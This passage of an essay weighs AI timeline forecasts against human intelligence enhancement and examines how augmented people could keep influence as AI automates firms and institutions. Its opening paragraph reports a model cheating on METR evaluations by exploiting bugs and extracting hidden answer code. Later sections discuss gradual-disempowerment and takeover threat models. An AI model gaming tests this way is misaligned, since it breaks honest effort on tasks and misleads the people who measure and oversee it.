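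Cheating also distorts estimates of a model's time horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

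Tasks inside companies are messier still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

AI may nevertheless be speeding up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges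 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

### Forecasts of automated coders and AGI

The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

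In August the AI Futures Project described a simple way to make such a forecast. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, and that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when the multiple reaches about 20. The time remaining is then:

**5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months**

That gives a date of spring 2028, counting from August 2026. If AI currently made programmers only 4 per cent faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the formula would give spring 2030. Doubling the five months to ten would also make the date nearly two years later. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates, though the same people chose the inputs for all three.

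Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments or companies.

AGI would come later than an automated coder, but perhaps not much later. Halstead thinks a gap of more than five years between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything would be quite unlikely if AI also sped up chip design and production. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within ten years and a substantial chance that it won't arrive for many decades.

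In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen questions the researcher Abram Demski, who gives about even odds that general AI will be rapidly improving itself by 2029. Benson-Tilsen thinks that current systems got most of their abilities by imitating human work, still need far more examples than a person to learn something, and are worse at inventing good new concepts. He also doubts that faster coding will do much for the most important research, which was never held up by a lack of code. METR's results on judgement fit his view. METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against it, but mostly concern tasks with clear answers.

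### When enhancement might be ready

A child conceived in 2030 is an optimistic case, because nobody yet has a method that produces large gains. One estimate in the discussion beneath *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. If the money arrived in 2027, the first such children would be old enough for research in the 2050s. One reader expected regulators to wait until a lightly modified generation had grown up healthy before allowing larger changes. That reader guessed 50 years, but admitted not having looked into it closely.

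Methods for enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects them to take decades to develop without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He gives his reasons in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*. Geneticists can learn from billions of living people, whereas a scientist testing a new implant waits a year for one result. Each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes might take several years. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and scientists can't use animals to test whether a treatment would make a person better at mathematics. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds that a newly enhanced adult might need another ten years to master an unfamiliar field.

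| Development | Estimated date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2027–2030 | AI advances as fast as is technically feasible |
| Researcher conceived in 2030 | About 2050 | Strong selection works within about three years |
| Researcher from a well-funded genetic programme | 2052–2057 | The programme starts in 2027 and takes five to ten years |
| Researcher from a second modified generation | About 2076 | Regulators wait for the first to grow up |
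| Adults with implants or edited brains | Decades away | Somebody finds a method that works |
| Emulated researcher | Later than the genetic programme | Benson-Tilsen's judgement of the difficulty |

Almost all the published estimates for enhancement come from Benson-Tilsen or from people arguing with him online. These estimates deserve less confidence than the AI forecasts, which are also uncertain but start from measured trends.

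### What ten years would be worth

The value of speeding up enhancement depends on the chance that AGI arrives during the years saved. Suppose the chance of AGI is the same in every year that begins without it. Then:

**chance of no AGI after n years = (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ**

The table starts at the end of 2026 and compares enhanced researchers ready at the end of 2060 with ones ready ten years earlier.

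| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds by | No AGI by end of 2050 | No AGI by end of 2060 | Gain from ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (early forecast) | 2033 | 8.0% | 2.8% | 5.2 points |
| 5% | 2040 | 29.2% | 17.5% | 11.7 points |
| 3% (late forecast) | 2049 | 48.1% | 35.5% | 12.6 points |

Enhanced researchers would most likely be too late under the early forecast, whichever date they were ready, but under the late forecast they would have about an even chance of being in time if they were ready in 2050. So someone can think that AGI will probably come first and still see a benefit in accelerating enhancement.

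Even the early forecast may overstate how much time there is for enhancement before AGI. It assumes a constant 10 per cent chance of AGI each year, which leaves a 43 per cent chance of no AGI by January 2035. Halstead gives only a 20 per cent chance of no automated coder by then. An automated coder isn't AGI, but anyone who expects AGI to follow within a few years should put the chance of reaching 2050 without AGI below the table's figure.

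The gains in the table also assume that enhanced people would remove the danger as soon as they started work. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen assumes that they take twenty years to grow up and then solve alignment in ten successive steps averaging two years each. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of AGI, having the enhancement method ready in 5 years instead of 15 lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.2 percentage points in this model.

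That calculation assumes that AGI is certain to end in catastrophe unless the plan finishes first, that the enhanced people will succeed if they have enough time, and that their existence doesn't affect when AGI arrives. If AGI had a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the enhanced people had a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment, the benefit would fall to about 0.6 percentage points. Reducing the risk of human extinction by that much could still be worth a lot of money, but the plan would have to compete with other uses of the money.

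Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would do well in that competition because so few people work on it. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third trying to accelerate human enhancement. Writing as TsviBT (2023), he had argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that some people should prepare for AGI arriving in 20 or 50 years while others prepare for the next ten. In *New cause area*, a reader accepted enhancement as a hedge of this kind but thought direct work on alignment was more tractable.

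### Pausing AI or speeding up biology

A pause in AI development helps enhancement in the same way as faster progress in biology, because both reduce the number of years in which AGI could arrive first. If AI companies stopped completely for ten years and then resumed at their old pace, the chance of reaching the end of 2050 without AGI would rise from 8 to 23 per cent under the early forecast, and from 48 to 65 per cent under the late one.

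Some AI research would probably continue during a real pause. *HIA and X-risk part 2* separates research that scales up known methods in huge data centres from theoretical research that needs only an ordinary computer. Inspectors could find the data centres by their chips and electricity use, but could hardly find every theorist. Even so, a pause that cut the yearly chance of AGI from 10 to 2 per cent until 2050 would leave a 62 per cent chance of reaching 2050 without AGI. That would help the augmentation plan far more than any likely advance in genetics.

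Benson-Tilsen replies that a pause without a longer-term plan only postpones the danger, and that enhancement is one of the few things that could make the extra years useful. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise wants a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China. According to an interview summary by Wiblin, he favours a mix of projects that would be useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

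Waiting also has a drawback, because people alive now would keep dying from ageing, which superintelligence might prevent. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a model that compares these deaths with the risk of extinction. In the model, the best delay before launching superintelligence is usually months or single-digit years. A longer delay is justified only if safety research moves at a moderate rate, because very fast research soon leaves little to wait for and very slow research achieves little during the wait. A pause long enough to raise a generation of enhanced scientists would make sense to someone who gives great weight to people not yet born, but many people who are old today would die before it ended.

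AI could also help biologists work faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses AI compressing a century of technological progress into a decade, with some fields speeding up more than others. Strong genetic enhancement would get only part of this benefit, because the children would still take twenty years to grow up. If AI cut ten years of laboratory work to one, the first enhanced researchers would be ready in 21 years instead of 30. Treatments for adults could gain more, although doctors would still have to watch how each patient changed. Emulation could gain the most, because a copy of an adult would not have to grow up.

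However, the same AI would also speed up AI research, which has far more money available. Biology would gain relative to AI only if companies kept their systems at roughly today's level and used them in laboratories. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* describes a similar scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, allowing 8 to 18 more years of science, perhaps with help from current AI.

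### Why enhancement might make AI safer

Enhanced people would not all work on alignment, particularly if anyone could use the technology. In his essay in favour of enhancement, tsvibt (Benson-Tilsen) relies partly on the reversal test, which Bostrom introduced in a paper on enhancing human intelligence. Benson-Tilsen argues that lowering intelligence would not reduce the danger from AI, so raising it probably would.

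The weak point is the claim about lowering intelligence. A less intelligent population would take longer to invent AGI, and anyone who thinks AGI would be fatal might welcome the delay. Benson-Tilsen would presumably reply that a less intelligent population would also be worse at regulating AI and understanding its risks. The conclusion then depends on which effect is larger, which the test can't measure. The test also works best for small changes in everyone's intelligence. Whether the average person should be slightly cleverer has little bearing on what would happen if a few thousand people had an IQ of 205.

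He also argues that human abundance would weaken the motive for building AGI. Companies promise that AGI will cure diseases, extend life and provide cheap energy. If millions of exceptionally clever people were already making progress toward these goals, the public would have less reason to accept the risk of AGI. A richer society could also afford more people to oversee AI development.

This might persuade voters but would do less to persuade companies. Enhanced scientists would still need salaries and sleep, while a company could run thousands of copies of an AI and keep the profits. Benson-Tilsen himself expects a fairly small effect on developers' motives, since many of them want money, power or status. The abundance would also arrive decades after it was promised, although a credible programme might affect public opinion sooner.

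A stronger argument is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Someone who only wants a powerful AI can try methods until one works, while someone who wants a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt and so has to understand the problem beforehand. Extra intelligence should therefore help her more than it helps the person who can learn by trial and error.

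Benson-Tilsen also expects enhanced people to put social pressure on AI developers. Today, a clever developer can dismiss warnings from outsiders who know less about AI than he does. That would be harder if large numbers of people who were plainly cleverer and better informed agreed that he was endangering everyone. This argument assumes that enhanced people would agree about the danger.

### Why it might speed up the wrong research

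In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives an argument against his own position: AI companies could make better use of extra talent than alignment researchers could. Someone improving AI can run many experiments and quickly see which ones work. A new training method can be combined with existing designs and data, so one discovery leads to others. Many teams can also work at once. Advances in chips, mathematics and neuroscience help too, because they contribute more easily to making some powerful mind than to making a safe one.

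Alignment researchers can't yet study the superintelligence they worry about, so their experiments may miss the most important problems. Much of their progress is learning why a whole class of solutions will fail. Newcomers have to understand those results before contributing, which makes it hard to divide the work among a thousand people. The work may also need patience, humility and sound judgement, which a programme that selects for IQ wouldn't necessarily increase.

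On this account, alignment needs a few people of extraordinary ability, while AI companies can also use large numbers of people who are only somewhat cleverer. Embryo selection as clinics now practise it would therefore favour the companies, and so would removing lead from children's surroundings. A reader of *New cause area* pointed out that one charity does this for less than a dollar per IQ point. Removing lead is worthwhile whatever happens with AI, because lead harms children, but the example shows that a general rise in intelligence has little to do with the plan to produce exceptional researchers.

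Suppose AI researchers need *C* more years to build AGI and alignment researchers need *A* more years to make it safe. If enhancement multiplies their speeds by *c* and *a*, alignment comes first only when:

**a ÷ c > A ÷ C**

If alignment needs 40 years and AGI needs 20, enhancement must speed up alignment more than twice as much as AGI for alignment to be solved first. If it doubles the speed of both, alignment takes 20 years and AGI takes 10, so AGI still comes first and everyone has ten fewer years to prepare.

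Enhancement might help regulation even less than it helps alignment. Legislators already have enough ideas to start restricting AI, but they need time to understand the danger, negotiate with other countries and resist lobbyists. Most of them would not be enhanced. If AI researchers became much faster while regulators stayed the same, enforcement could fail suddenly, as it sometimes has against online piracy. Enhancement could also divide the public or cause conflict between countries, leaving governments with less attention for AI.

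Some of the harm could come before any enhanced child grew up. AI companies might hurry to finish AGI before cleverer people could replace them or stop them. If one country raised a generation of enhanced children and refused to share the method, a rival government might turn to AGI to avoid falling behind. An open programme would reduce the danger from rival governments, but it would also supply more talent to AI companies in every country.

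Benson-Tilsen's best answer to these arguments is that people of present ability may be unable to solve alignment. If so, *A* has no finite value today, and a first real chance of solving it might justify even a great acceleration of AI research. Someone who thinks current researchers could solve alignment with enough time has much more to lose from the acceleration.

### If unaligned AGI would not kill everyone

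Both essays assume that building AGI will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment first. Under that assumption, everything that brings AGI closer is harmful, and weakening the motive to build it has no downside. Several of the arguments change for the many people who think AGI would be dangerous but would probably turn out well.

The abundance argument weakens the most. Cures discovered by enhanced people would still be good, but they might delay an AGI that would have discovered more. Social pressure on developers would also weaken, because well-informed people would disagree about whether to stop. The surgeon argument remains mostly as strong for any harm that people can't undo, but is weaker if developers can recover from their early mistakes. The reversal test still applies, since it doesn't depend on the size of the danger.

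If AI is unlikely to turn out badly, AI companies might still absorb most of the talent, but this would not be a decisive objection, because faster progress would bring benefits as well as risks. The fear that rivals would hurry is serious whether the chance of a bad outcome is 90 per cent or 5, because a company that cuts short its safety tests to beat an enhanced generation raises that chance.

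### Which should come first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people from them. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them will arrive eventually. For example, a country is safer if it develops a vaccine before anyone can manufacture the disease.

For AI, the principle clearly favours better alignment methods over more powerful systems. It is harder to apply to enhancement, which could speed up both. Supporters want enhancement before AGI because they expect cleverer people to handle AGI better. Critics consider enhancement dangerous, or at best somewhere between dangerous and protective, because they expect much of the extra intelligence to go into AI. Emulation has the further problem that partial discoveries about the brain could help AI companies before anyone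 had a working emulation.

A reader of *New cause area* proposed the opposite order. Developers would first build an aligned superintelligence and then use it to enhance people far more quickly and safely than biologists could alone. This order is clearly better if current researchers can solve alignment. But Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen believe they can't, in which case people might not survive to the second step.

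Some of the disagreement is about whether anyone can still make enhancement arrive before AGI. A philanthropist can fund stem-cell research, but even if a strong genetic method were ready in 2030, AI companies would have twenty more years to build AGI before the first children were old enough to help. If the forecasts of early AGI are right, only governments or the AI companies could put enhancement first, by slowing AI development.

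## Whether augmented people could keep up with AI

Even if augmentation arrives in time, AI will keep improving afterwards. By 2070, for example, some people might have implants, selected genomes or digital copies of themselves, while companies ran AI systems with no human component. Augmented people would need to stay useful, or at least influential, for as long as they coexisted with these systems.

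Ray Kurzweil expects people to keep up with AI by merging with it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will connect their brains to the cloud during the 2030s and expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. If he is right, people won't fall behind, because every improvement in AI will also improve the people connected to it.

### Buterin's case for merging

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more cautious case in an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. Even if AI didn't kill everyone and no government used it to set up a dictatorship, he would dislike the result, because machines far cleverer than people would make every important decision and people would live like pets. If a superintelligence is going to run the world, he wants it to be a human one. He doesn't claim to know how to create one,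 and suggests exploring about ten routes at once.

Like Benson-Tilsen, Buterin thinks a pause in AI development needs a longer-term plan, because he expects that even a laptop will eventually be able to run a superintelligence. Merging gives people a goal, and a large brain-interface industry would have the money and motive to argue against AI that works separately from people. Coinlive reports that he later also proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and creating a way to pause AI hardware worldwide.

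Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* supports merging for a different reason. It argues that limiting AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, so people will need new technology to stay in control of the world, including ways to merge more closely with machines.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, called this a false hope. He compared a merged person to an aircraft built around a live bird. The bird can't help the aircraft cross the Atlantic, so a designer who wants speed leaves it out. Companies and countries that adopt AI to keep up with their rivals would have the same reason to drop the human part later. Merging would therefore preserve human influence only if governments banned AGI that works without people. Enforcing that ban could require much of the surveillance that Hyperdimensional aims to avoid.

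Buterin replied that flight is easy to define, whereas intelligence includes the ability to handle allies, rivals and liars, which people have evolved to do. He added that developers already build AI around people in a sense, since they train it on text and video that people made. This is a good reason to expect human abilities to remain useful for a while. But engineers can study birds closely and still build an aircraft with no bird in it. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually push the human part out. His own argument depends on the same pressure, because he expects whoever hands all decisions to machines to win any contest that remains.

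### The slowest part of the work

A formula from computing shows how much a slow human part would matter. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that using more processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. For work divided between people and AI, his law becomes:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)**

Here h is the share of the original working time that people must still provide, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. Suppose a project used to take 1,000 hours, h is 5 per cent and s is 1,000. People must still work for 50 hours, and AI does the other 950 hours' work in 57 minutes. The project now takes about 51 hours, which is only about 20 times faster. A rival that uses AI for everything finishes in one hour. Even an infinitely fast AI would save the mixed team less than one more hour.

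Faster people would help much more. The table assumes AI works 1,000 times faster than an ordinary person and compares ordinary people with people who work five times faster. The 2026 estimates suggested an emulated person could run at about that speed.

| People's share of the original work | Speed-up with ordinary people | Speed-up with people five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 48 |
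| 5% | 20 | 91 |
| 1% | 91 | 334 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 834 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Augmentation therefore helps the mixed team a great deal, but the team is still slower than its fully automated rival. For the team to reach even half the rival's speed with people still doing 5 per cent of the work, those people would have to work about 48 times faster than they do now.

The formula assumes that people and AI take turns, that the human share stays fixed, and that the rival's work is equally good. A slower team may still win if its people prevent expensive mistakes. A manager can also start a second project while AI works on the first, but if each project needs 50 hours of her time, she still finishes only about 20 times as many as before. Hiring more managers would let the company finish more projects, but each would still take about 51 hours. That delay matters much more in a cyberattack or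 a stock market than in house-building.

The gap also shrinks when some of the work is physical and can't be sped up. If the same project includes a 200-hour test, the mixed team takes about 251 hours and the automated team takes 201. A customer might accept waiting about 25% longer to know that a person had checked the work.

People could also give up most of the work and keep only the main decisions. If they kept 0.1 per cent of the work, a mixed team would run at half its rival's speed. A company's directors may meet six times a year and still control it, but they depend on managers to tell them the truth. People who checked so little would depend on AI in the same way, so someone would first have to solve alignment.

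### How slower firms lose their lead

A slower firm can survive for years if it starts out large, so it also matters how differences in growth add up. Suppose firms that combine people with AI begin with nine times the total resources of fully automated firms. The automated firms catch up after:

**years = log(9) ÷ log((1 + a) ÷ (1 + m))**

Here a is the yearly growth of automated firms and m that of mixed firms. If mixed firms grow by 10 per cent a year and automated firms by 30, the lead is gone in about 13 years. After another 13 the automated firms are nine times as large. Smaller differences leave much more time:

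| Yearly growth of automated firms | Years to catch up with mixed firms growing 10% |
|---|---|
| 12% | 122 |
| 15% | 49 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 30% | 13 |
| 50% | 7 |

No one in the mixed firms has to become poorer. In the 13-year case, these firms have grown to 3.5 times their original size by the time the automated firms match them in size. People might be richer than ever before while their share of the economy falls from 90 to 50 per cent and then to 10.

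Real growth rates would not stay constant, since land, energy or customers could run short, and a mixed firm could automate or buy a rival. A government could also change the result by requiring firms to employ people for certain decisions, or by taxing away two-thirds of the automated firms' growth, which would cut that growth from 30 per cent to 10.

If ordinary people own the automated firms, they can grow richer without doing any of the work. Some work will also stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Audiences still watch chess grandmasters even though any good chess program would beat them, and many patients may always want a human nurse. But those customers need money of their own, and automated firms that trade mainly with one another might have no use for such work.

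### Institutions that stop needing people

Money is only one source of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The paper suggests it may matter even more that institutions can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to avoid driving too many of them to revolt.

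AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people even if no AI system plots against anyone. If companies replace their staff with AI because it is cheaper, the government gets more of its revenue from AI profits and has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to the people they govern. Taxing automated firms to pay everyone an income would let people buy food, but it could weaken their political position further, because they would rely on a government that no longer needs them.

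In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose their influence, much as in the 13-year example. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. They might still hold elections and sign laws in that situation, but doing so would not affect what happened.

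This account relies on reasoning and historical comparison, and there are exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive income that doesn't come from workers, but Norway still needs its citizens to run its courts, police and army. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs during it.

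Augmentation could slow this process by keeping people useful. A government that relied on augmented engineers and officials would still have to keep them healthy and fairly content, and lawmakers would have more time to pass protections. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest include AI delegates, which would argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. These delegates are a form of augmentation, but they work only if they are aligned with the people they represent.

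Augmentation could also speed up the process by making each transfer of authority look like an improvement. Suppose an official uses AI to draft decisions on disability benefits. In her first year she changes one draft in five. Five years later she handles fifty times as many claims and changes one draft in a thousand. Another AI system hears the appeals. Her productivity has risen every year, so her employer would say that AI had augmented her. But an applicant who persuades her that the rules are cruel now gains almost nothing.

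Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question. Productivity can't be used to distinguish the two, but an employer could record how often a person's judgement changes the result, whether she could still do the work if the system failed, and what happens when she refuses to approve something. A check in any single year could easily miss a loss of influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests tracking such changes over time, so that people might notice the loss before the worst effects.

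### What competition selects for

People might keep their jobs but lose much of what makes their lives worth living. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers a future in which minds can copy themselves and compete freely for resources. A mind that spends time on friendship, music or play earns less than one that only works, so it can afford fewer copies. After many rounds of copying, most minds would do nothing but work. If consciousness itself made a mind slower or more expensive, competition could eliminate that too. Bostrom argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, by changing which kinds of mind prosper.

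Competition has previously spread ways of life that were worse for individuals. Many early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than earlier hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed far more people on the same land, and farming communities displaced most hunter-gatherer communities. Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to emulated people in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future where most of the population consists of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he considers this a real fear, and that in such a world his first instinct might be to leave on a spacecraft at nearly the speed of light.

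The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that evolutionary pressure will tend to favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* replies that, even in a competitive market, people can select AI systems for obedience and gentleness, as breeders do with domestic animals. It agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

This reply addresses selfishness better than it addresses Bostrom's worry. An employer who chooses the most obedient and tireless workers will get workers who harm nobody, but may also select against humour and curiosity. The change could also happen without generations of copying. If an implant could suppress boredom, a warehouse manager could reward workers for using it on every shift, and within a year a worker might lose the restlessness that would once have made her look for a better job.

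### Pressure on people who decline

Augmentation can be legally voluntary and still hard to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become so involved in social and cultural life that people who avoid it are increasingly disadvantaged, just as it is hard to deal with the legal system without a lawyer. An implant would make the choice harder. A radiologist couldn't leave it at the hospital as she can her employer's software, and removing it could require another operation. If all her colleagues got implants too, none of them would gain an advantage over the others, but all would have taken the risk of surgery.

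Soldiers have less freedom than employees to refuse implants. Armed forces are already interested, and *AI as IA* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation assessment of how the American military might use brain-computer interfaces. An army that feared its enemy's implants could make implants a condition of serving in certain units. This would affect civilians too. Kulveit and colleagues count soldiers' ability to refuse orders among the limits on a government's power, and that limit might disappear if commanders could monitor soldiers' reactions through an implant, even though every soldier was still human.

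Users of an implant would also depend on the firm that made it. In 2022 IEEE Spectrum reported that Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 blind people had received. The supplier of an AI implant could also raise its price, change its behaviour or cut off a customer who relied on it to think. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) warns of unequal power between those who control AI and those it influences.

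In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, asks who would own the computers that uploaded people lived on and who would be allowed to join them. Torres answers that billionaires who already build bunkers and gated communities will never let the masses in. The essay also argues that uploaded people would share memories so freely that they would merge into a "digital hive mind" and form a new species.

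Supporters answer that technology becomes cheaper. Kurzweil often points out that early mobile phones were expensive and worked badly, while billions of people can now afford good ones. Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the development of brain interfaces, so that private companies don't control them. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them cooperate without taking away their freedom.

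Torres is probably wrong that companies would exclude nearly everyone, since a company can earn far more from a billion customers than from a few thousand. The prediction of a hive mind is also speculative, and it concerns uploading rather than implants. Cheap access wouldn't settle who owns the technology, so the likelier danger is that nearly everyone could merge, but only on the supplier's terms. People who can afford a phone still don't control the network or the company that writes its software. Open-source designs would give users more control of their implants, but most would still have to rent computing power for the AI they connect to.

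### Rules that would preserve influence

Augmented people could keep their influence over much faster machines only if rules limited what the machines' owners could gain by leaving people out. Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue. The table adds some protections for individuals and shows whether each rule would also help people who declined augmentation.

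| Rule | How it preserves influence | Does it protect unaugmented people? |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve critical decisions | Firms can't gain speed by removing people | Only if an unaugmented person may give the approval |
| AI systems may not own assets or run companies | People keep the profits and the final say | Yes, if many people own shares |
| Taxes on automated firms pay everyone an income | People can live without wages | Yes, while voters can still remove the government |
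| Users control their implants and can change supplier | No company can alter its customers' thinking at will | Indirectly, because augmented voters and officials stay independent |
| Everyone has an equal vote and may refuse augmentation | Influence doesn't depend on ability | Yes, if employers and armies must also respect refusal |

The rules would be hard to enforce because breaking them would bring such a large advantage. In the earlier example, a firm that ignored a requirement to leave 5 per cent of the work to people could work 51 times as fast. A country that ignored it could overtake those that complied, so the rule would have to cover every major economy. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

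People may also distrust whoever enforces the rules. In nine small online polls in 2023, Buterin asked whether people would rather delay very advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it with a ten-year head start. In all nine, most respondents chose the delay, whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers aren't a representative sample, but the result suggests that a rule binding everyone equally would be easier to defend than one that exempted its enforcer.

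Even a perfectly enforced ban on fully automated firms would leave unaugmented people competing with augmented ones. If firms run by augmented people grew by 10 per cent a year and those run by unaugmented people by 5, a nine-to-one lead for the unaugmented would disappear in about 47 years. Augmented people might also dominate the jobs that the oversight rule created, since they could plausibly claim that nobody else understood the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a measure of humanity's overall influence doesn't show how people share it. The measure could stay high even if most people lost their influence.

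Import AI (2025) describes a hopeful future with a tax on computing power and a vast welfare system, in which some people merge with machines or upload themselves while others stay unaugmented on Earth. Powerful machines watch over both groups. The people who merged may have more interesting lives, but they have no more control than those who stayed, and both groups are safe only because the machines treat them well.

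Unaugmented people would need rights that didn't depend on being useful, such as those that protect children and retired people today. Those rights have lasted partly because working adults were once children, expect to grow old and love people in both groups. Augmented people might feel the same about their unaugmented parents and friends. But an AI system would respect such rights only if its makers had aligned it to do so or someone could force it to. If its makers had aligned it, nobody would have to keep up with AI to be safe from it, and people could choose augmentation for its own benefits.
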